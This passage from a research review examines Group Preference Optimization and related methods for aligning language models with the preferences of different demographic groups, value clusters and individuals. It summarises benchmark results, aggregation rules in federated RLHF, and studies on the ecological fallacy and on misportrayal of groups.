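Zhao and colleagues proposed using GPO as a reward for training a language model, but did not try it. In December 2025, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki tried this with PluralLLM's predictors in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. They gave a small Gemma model questions from GlobalOpinionQA and asked how "a typical group" would answer. The model replied with either a probability for each option or a ranking of the options. Each country's predictor then scored the reply by how close it was to that country's predicted answers.

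The server combined these scores into one reward by taking their average, minimum or maximum, or by an adaptive rule. The adaptive rule gives group g the weight

α_g = exp((1 − h_g)/0.1) / Σ over all groups j of exp((1 − h_j)/0.1),

where h_g is the group's score so far. With two groups at 0.9 and 0.7, the weaker one gets 88% of the weight. The combined reward is the logarithm of the average of exp(α_g × r_g), where r_g is the group's current score, so groups with larger weights have more influence on training. Once the fairness index reaches 0.9, the rule switches to a plain average.

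When the model replied with probabilities and the reward was based on the Wasserstein distance, the four rules gave similar results, with fairness indices of 0.98 or 0.99. The rules differed more when the model replied with rankings. Srewa and colleagues scored the rankings with a "Borda" measure, which gives credit for each option in exactly the right place and more credit for the top places. With this measure as the reward, the adaptive rule had a mean score of 0.61 and a fairness index of 0.95, against 0.58 and 0.92 for plain averaging. But the worst-served country scored slightly higher under plain averaging, at 0.47 against 0.45. The paper's text gives the worst-served country's score under the adaptive rule as 0.61, but its results table lists 0.61 as the mean score.

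*APPA* (April 2026) smooths each group's history so that a single bad batch doesn't swing the weights, and raises the switching threshold to 0.99. It tests three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on both countries and US demographic groups. The paper reports that the worst-served group gained up to 28% over plain averaging. This figure matches Gemma's rankings on the country data, where the lowest country score was 0.461 with APPA and 0.359 with averaging. The lowest score before any training was 0.434, so APPA improved on the original model by only about 6%, and most of the 28% comes from averaging having lowered the score.

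The results for probabilities are stronger. Gemma's lowest score for any country rose from 0.672 before training to 0.812 with averaging and 0.843 with APPA. The results for US groups are mixed. For rankings, using the minimum score as the reward gave the worst-off group a slightly higher score than APPA did in two of the three models. For probabilities, using the minimum also gave the smallest model a higher mean score than APPA did (0.823 against 0.780).

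Both studies measured success against the predictors' estimates instead of real survey answers, partly because many countries lacked answers to some questions. They thus used the same predictor to train and evaluate their models. If the predictor was wrong about a country, a model that reproduced the error would have scored well.

Both studies also trained one model to give every group the same answer. When two countries disagree, changing the weights can only move the compromise closer to one country's view. GPO's predictions help determine where the compromise falls, but users no longer get answers adapted to their own group.

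### Direct comparisons with rival methods

Many papers cite GPO without testing it. Poddar and colleagues discuss it as a method for multiple-choice answers but compare VPL only with other methods. Yao and colleagues tested a baseline "inspired by GPO", but it is a form of in-context fine-tuning, which was the strongest alternative to GPO in the original experiments.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, by Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, includes a version of GPO. They built a benchmark from real conversations in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, and PRISM, an international dataset that focuses on values and controversial topics. They kept users with at least five comparisons, then removed questions that left no room for personal taste and comparisons on which five AI judges all agreed. This left 131 Chatbot Arena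 users and 723 PRISM users, of whom 89 and 378, respectively, were test users.

Their own method, SynthesizeMe, prompts a language model to guess why a user made each choice. It keeps the explanations that best predict the user's other choices, turns them into a written persona, and adds the most informative examples. The result is a prompt, so the method can work without training. To run GPO on the same data, they embedded each conversation together with both candidate answers and had the transformer predict which one the user preferred, using the user's earlier choices as context.

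The table gives accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B and 95% confidence intervals. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| GPO | 56.7% ± 4.1 | 56.5% ± 1.2 |
| VPL | 54.9% ± 5.7 | 58.2% ± 1.8 |
| PAL | 56.7% ± 5.8 | 54.2% ± 1.7 |
| Llama as judge, no user information | 53.7% ± 4.1 | 52.8% ± 1.2 |
| Llama as judge, SynthesizeMe prompt | 61.6% ± 4.0 | 55.2% ± 1.3 |
| Reward model without personalisation | 68.3% ± 5.5 | 64.3% ± 1.7 |
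| Same reward model with SynthesizeMe prompts | 69.7% ± 5.3 | 62.7% ± 1.7 |

GPO did better than chance on both datasets, but its interval overlaps those of VPL and PAL. The ranking of the methods also depends on the base model. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama, PAL scored 60.6% on Chatbot Arena and GPO scored 53.9%.

The reward model without personalisation did much better than all three, but it had far more data. It could learn from tens of thousands of unfiltered comparisons, including those of users with too little history for the other methods. The benchmark's training split contains only 23 Chatbot Arena users and 280 PRISM users, very few for a method that has to learn how people differ. The last two rows are a fairer test of personalisation, and the SynthesizeMe prompts made no clear difference there.

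These results also bear on whether GPO can handle questions that other people haven't answered, which the original survey experiments left open. Chatbot Arena and PRISM users wrote their own questions, and on these GPO was only six or seven points better than guessing. The drop may also have occurred because a single person's choice can be careless or arbitrary, whereas a group's answer share summarises many people, and because the filtering had left the harder comparisons.

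### A test without earlier choices

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, started from 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met these wishes and another that deliberately avoided them. For meeting the user's wishes, human raters gave the first kind of answer an average of about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. The first kind also scored somewhat higher on general quality, at 4.9 to 5.0 against 4.3 to 4.7.

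With only one question per user, GPO had no earlier choices to adapt from. Ma and colleagues confirm in their appendix that the standard version received only the question and the two answers. They trained it on Chatbot Arena comparisons, so in this test it predicted which answer people generally prefer. A second version also received a persona that a language model had written from the user's past questions. The table shows accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B, without and with the persona. The last column shows average accuracy over the three domains for the 3-billion-parameter Llama without a persona.

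| Method | Arts | Lifestyle | Society | Smaller Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 58.8% / 60.6% | 66.5% / 66.6% | 67.6% / 68.5% | 64.0% |
| VPL | 58.3% / 62.7% | 67.3% / 70.5% | 67.0% / 66.7% | 54.9% |
| PAL | 48.8% / 52.0% | 49.3% / 56.7% | 51.5% / 57.3% | 58.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 59.3% / 60.7% | 57.5% / 60.3% | 60.9% / 62.4% | 70.4% |

Without a persona, GPO and VPL were about equally accurate, and PAL was close to chance. PAL's result is weak evidence of how well the original method works, because Ma and colleagues had to replace its fitted user weights with a network that predicts them. Adding the persona raised GPO's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.8 points. This is at most weak evidence that the persona helped, because the margin of error for other reward models on the same questions was about three points. The ranking was different with the smaller Llama, where the ordinary reward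 model came first and VPL last.

The best general model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 72.4%, 75.9% and 75.5% without any information about the user. A good general judge can do well because each user shares some preferences with most people, and the preferred answers were slightly better overall. Ma and colleagues say in one place that Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers and in another that a Qwen model did. If Gemini did, it was judging its own writing. When they gave Gemini the user's actual list of wishes, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. The hard part is therefore working out what the user wants. GPO does this from context examples, which this test did not provide.

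A reward model's accuracy at picking the better of two answers is also only a proxy for how well it helps a chatbot write good ones. Ma and colleagues used six general reward models to choose among 16 candidate answers and to train a small language model with PPO. Accuracy on their benchmark had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the quality of the chosen answers and 0.37 with that of the trained model's answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both correlations were higher than those for the SynthesizeMe benchmark, but estimates from six models are very uncertain. The least accurate reward model led to the second-best answers in both tests.

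## 2023 to 2026: can demographic groups stand for people's preferences?

Zhao and colleagues define a group as any collection of agents, so GPO's context examples can come from any set of people. One of their tests treats individuals as groups. But their main tests use countries and 22 US groups, and each US group is defined by one attribute, such as being Hindu or having an income under $30,000.

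Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a description of the group improves GPO's predictions. They used the base language model to embed a short text, such as a statement that the respondent lives in the Northeast, and attached the embedding to every context example and target. Scores on the US data fell with all three shares of training groups, from 0.920 to 0.900, from 0.926 to 0.916 and from 0.946 to 0.926, though the middle drop is smaller than the variation between runs. They suggest that GPO's transformer lacks a language model's knowledge of the world, and so can't use a description of an unfamiliar group. This is plausible, because the transformer trains from scratch on at most about 18 groups.

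Observed answers helped GPO where labels did not, but this doesn't show whether the groups were well chosen, because both versions of GPO had the same target, the average answers of people who share an attribute, and the context examples were averages for those same people. Whether the groups are well chosen depends on how much their members have in common and whether another way of dividing people would better capture their disagreements.

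### The case for demographic groups

Demographic groups make it clear whose views a developer is comparing. Survey organisations already record attributes such as sex, age, party and religion, so developers can check a model against existing data. A model that serves 90% of people well and 10% badly looks good on average, but a breakdown by group can reveal who the 10% are.

These groups also appear to judge chatbots differently. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated emotional awareness about 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants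 rated it 44% higher than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating rather than a distance on the five-point scale.

Ali and colleagues looked at four attributes and five kinds of rating, and found significant effects in only seven of the 20 combinations. For example, politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings, and gender had no significant effect on ratings of emotional awareness.

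They then fine-tuned seven language models separately on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and the gap between White and Black raters was 0.046. These effects are consistent but small. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on majority votes. How the researchers handled disagreement therefore changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the difference between using men's and women's ratings.

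GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers, so the experiment shows that a group's ratings change how a model behaves, but not that the group's members prefer the result. A model trained on Black participants' ratings may score lower on emotional awareness because GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness differently than those participants do.

Members of the same group also disagreed with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

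### How well labels predict individuals

Two groups can differ clearly on average even when group membership is a poor guide to what any one person thinks. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another group of equal size support a policy. If support counts as 1 and opposition as 0, the variance of individual answers across both groups is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance of the two group averages around the overall 50% is 0.1² = 0.01. Group membership therefore explains 0.01/0.25, or 4%, of the variation between people, despite the gap of 20 percentage points. Assuming that individuals resemble their group's average is called the ecological fallacy.

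Real figures are often this low. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) analysed ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. Information about the raters explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation, while similar information explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. That figure includes attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, so it overstates how much demographics alone explain. But the regressions ignored interactions between attributes, which might explain more.

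Hu and Collier also put this information into prompts and had language models predict survey answers. The best models did well on questions where the information was a good predictor of people's answers. Where it explained less than 10% of the variation in those answers, the prompts had little effect.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether group membership adds anything to what a model learns from a person's own ratings. The researchers used toxicity ratings from 5,002 people and a model with a separate output layer for each person. They then added layers shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people at random to groups of the same sizes. Models with the real groups did no better than models with random groups or no group layers. The researchers caution that single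 attributes may be too coarse, since being a man can mean different things depending on education.

In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues therefore tried combinations of attributes. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people on five tasks, including judging offensiveness and politeness. In some versions, the input included the rater's age, gender, race and education; in others, it included an ID number. When the same raters appeared in training and testing, the attributes improved predictions, but the ID number improved them much more. For new raters, the attributes made almost no difference.

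The attributes had helped mostly because they identified individual raters. The improvement was largest for raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, because the model could link them to their earlier ratings, and it was small for raters with common combinations. All the raters were from the United States, so labels such as nationality may work differently.

GPO mainly predicts a group's answer shares, so these studies don't show that its predictions are wrong. The studies matter when a developer uses those predictions to choose an answer for one person. In the 60/40 example, giving everyone their group's favourite answer would satisfy 60% of people, compared with 50% if the answer were chosen by coin toss.

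### Labels, past choices and stated wishes

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* directly compares demographic details with a user's earlier choices. The researchers used Llama models as judges to predict which answers PRISM users would prefer. The table shows accuracy for three kinds of prompt, with a margin of error of about 1.25 points.

| Llama model | No user information | Demographic details | Examples of the user's choices |
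|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 51.7% | 55.0% | 51.7% |
| 8 billion | 52.8% | 54.1% | 54.9% |
| 70 billion | 54.4% | 53.9% | 57.8% |

The researchers conclude that interactions are more useful than demographics. This holds for the largest model, but the smallest one improved with demographic details and not with examples. Larger models may be better at inferring a person's tastes from a few choices. GPO scored 55.3%, 56.5% and 55.7% with the three base models. It beat the demographic prompt with all three, though only narrowly with the smallest. However, GPO had also been trained on other users' choices.

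Zhao and colleagues' test on individuals suggests the same. One of the baselines that GPO beat was a prompt listing details such as a person's age, sex, region, income, religion, race and political ideology. GPO instead used 12 of the person's own answers, and it had also been trained on data from other participants.

A person can also state a preference directly. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), a later paper by Siyan Zhao and others, introduces PrefEval, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots act on preferences users stated or implied earlier in a conversation. The researchers tested ten language models on 20 topics, with conversations of up to 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Without special prompting, accuracy fell below 10% once a conversation exceeded ten turns. Reminders helped but left considerable room for improvement.

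These results describe models from early 2025 or before, so they are a poor guide to current ones. PrefEval also has no demographic groups, so it can't show whether labels work better or worse than stated wishes. But it does show that personalisation can fail in a separate way, when a system has the right information about a person and doesn't use it.

### Misrepresenting a group

Prompting a language model with a group label can also lead it to misrepresent the people in that group. For *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected free-text answers from 3,200 people, covering 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers then prompted four language models to answer as members of each group.

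When asked what life is like for someone with a given identity, the models often gave answers that were closer to the imitations. This difference was statistically significant in 18 of 24 comparisons across models and measures for people with impaired vision, 16 of 24 for non-binary people, and 23 of 24 for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see images of crowds at the border. The researchers did not find that answers were closer to the imitations when they asked for toxicity judgments.

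Wang and colleagues attribute the misportrayal to training text, which often mentions an identity when outsiders write about it but rarely records the author's own. They also found that the models flattened groups, giving a narrower range of answers than real members did. Training rewards the most likely text, which discourages less common views. Making the models' word choices more random reduced the flattening, and using names associated with a group instead of labels reduced the misportrayal, but both problems remained. The study used 2023 models, though the researchers expect the same problems in later models trained the same way.

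GPO avoids the first problem because it starts from members' own answers. Its predictions can also preserve the range of opinion in a group. But Wang and colleagues' third concern still applies. They argue that using identity to predict views treats it as an important difference between people, even if it doesn't matter for the question being asked.

### Grouping people by their values

Researchers can instead look for groups in people's answers. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model used this value profile to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers compared profiles with demographic details and with the original ratings, which they called examples. They measured how useful each was by

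information = loss without it − loss with it,

where the loss is the average of −log p, and p is the probability the model gives to a person's real answer.

Across the four largest datasets, examples were generally the most informative, followed by profiles and then demographics. The profiles kept more than 70% of the information in the examples. Demographics usually gave a small and statistically insignificant improvement. The exception was OpinionQA, where demographics were more informative than profiles because political affiliation predicts answers to political surveys well.

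This exception matters for GPO because Zhao and colleagues ran their US tests on OpinionQA, where demographic groups probably look more useful than they would for choosing between chatbot answers about cooking or grief. Evidence from toxicity ratings suggests the same limit.

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into clusters, each with one shared value profile. On OpinionQA, four clusters predicted answers better than self-described political ideology did. The clusters still closely matched ideology, and one consisted almost entirely of conservatives. On a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, two clusters were enough to predict ratings better than country did. Those clusters mixed demographic groups and reflected how sensitive people were to toxic language.

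GPO could use such clusters as its groups, since it allows any collection of people to be a group. A newcomer would have to answer some questions before a developer could assign them to a cluster, whereas their demographic label may already be on file. The profiles are also guesses, since several sets of values could explain the same ratings.

### Errors that averages hide

A model can score well overall and still make large errors within groups, whichever groups a developer chooses. In the earlier example, a model matches the overall share of 50% but reverses two groups' real shares of 80% and 20%. With only two options, GPO's alignment score is 1 minus the error in the share, so the model scores a perfect 1 for the population but 0.4 for each group. A uniform guess would also score 1 for the population, but 0.7 for each group.

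A model might also predict conservatives' average answer correctly while reversing the views of younger and older conservatives. This is an argument for smaller groups, such as those defined by a combination of age, ideology and sex.

Smaller groups bring more sampling error. If 50% of a sample of n people choose an answer, the standard error of that share is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n).

If 50% of a sample of 100 people prefer an answer, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. A representative survey of 10,000 Americans would include about 100 Hindus. Splitting a survey of 1,000 people by two sexes, four races and three ideologies leaves about 42 people per group on average, with a standard error of nearly 8 points.

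Differences between methods can be smaller than this. Adding group descriptions changed GPO's average score by only 0.01 to 0.02, equivalent to 1 or 2 percentage points on a question with two options. Averaging over 500 questions cancels much of the random error. But the same people answer many of the questions, so an unrepresentative sample could distort many results in the same direction.

GPO's "few-shot" label obscures some of the data collection this requires. The 15 or 20 context examples are questions, and enough people must answer each one for its answer shares to be reliable. A new group of ten people could supply 15 examples, but each share would have a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

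Wu and Bodhwani advise researchers to report the sample size and uncertainty of each subgroup estimate alongside the overall score. They also advise comparing broad and narrow groups on the same questions and testing combinations of attributes absent from training. For very small groups, researchers can use information from related groups if they state their assumptions. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend including questions on which groups agree, because a model that predicts differences there is reproducing stereotypes. In their view, labels are best for defining and checking whose answers a test uses, and shouldn't imply that a group has one typical view.

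### Who chooses the groups?

The 22 groups in GPO's US tests show how much this choice matters. The income groups are people with incomes below $30,000 and people with incomes above $100,000. The education groups are college graduates and people who did not finish high school. The religious groups include Hindus, Jews and Muslims but not Catholics. This selection is reasonable for testing a method on contrasting groups, but in a real service, a high-school graduate who earns $50,000 would not belong to any of the income or education groups.

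Other people belong to several groups at once. A Black conservative Protestant woman fits four of the 22, and GPO would make a separate prediction for each but has no rule for combining the predictions. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the usual method, a weighted average, recovers the population's views only if the groups don't overlap and together include everyone. The developer could create a group for her exact combination, but would then have fewer people to learn from. Using her own answers avoids the problem if she is willing to provide them.

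Sorensen and colleagues raise a moral objection to assigning people to demographic groups. People don't choose where they are born or what economic opportunities they have, but they can reflect on their values and change them. Representing people by values they endorse may therefore be fairer. A written value profile also lets people see and correct what a system has inferred about them, although some may not want a system to infer their values at all. The researchers still support collecting demographic information to check whether a system treats groups fairly.

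Zhao and colleagues warn that GPO can align a model with a group's preferences even when those preferences are harmful, and that its outputs may reflect biased or offensive views in the training data or context examples. They add that people could misuse answers tailored to a group to persuade its members to act unethically. Following a group's preferences can also harm some of its own members. If most of a country's respondents are hostile to a religious minority, a chatbot that follows the country's average will express that hostility to users who belong to the minority. Zhao and colleagues leave the problem of following a group's preferences without amplifying harmful ones to future work.
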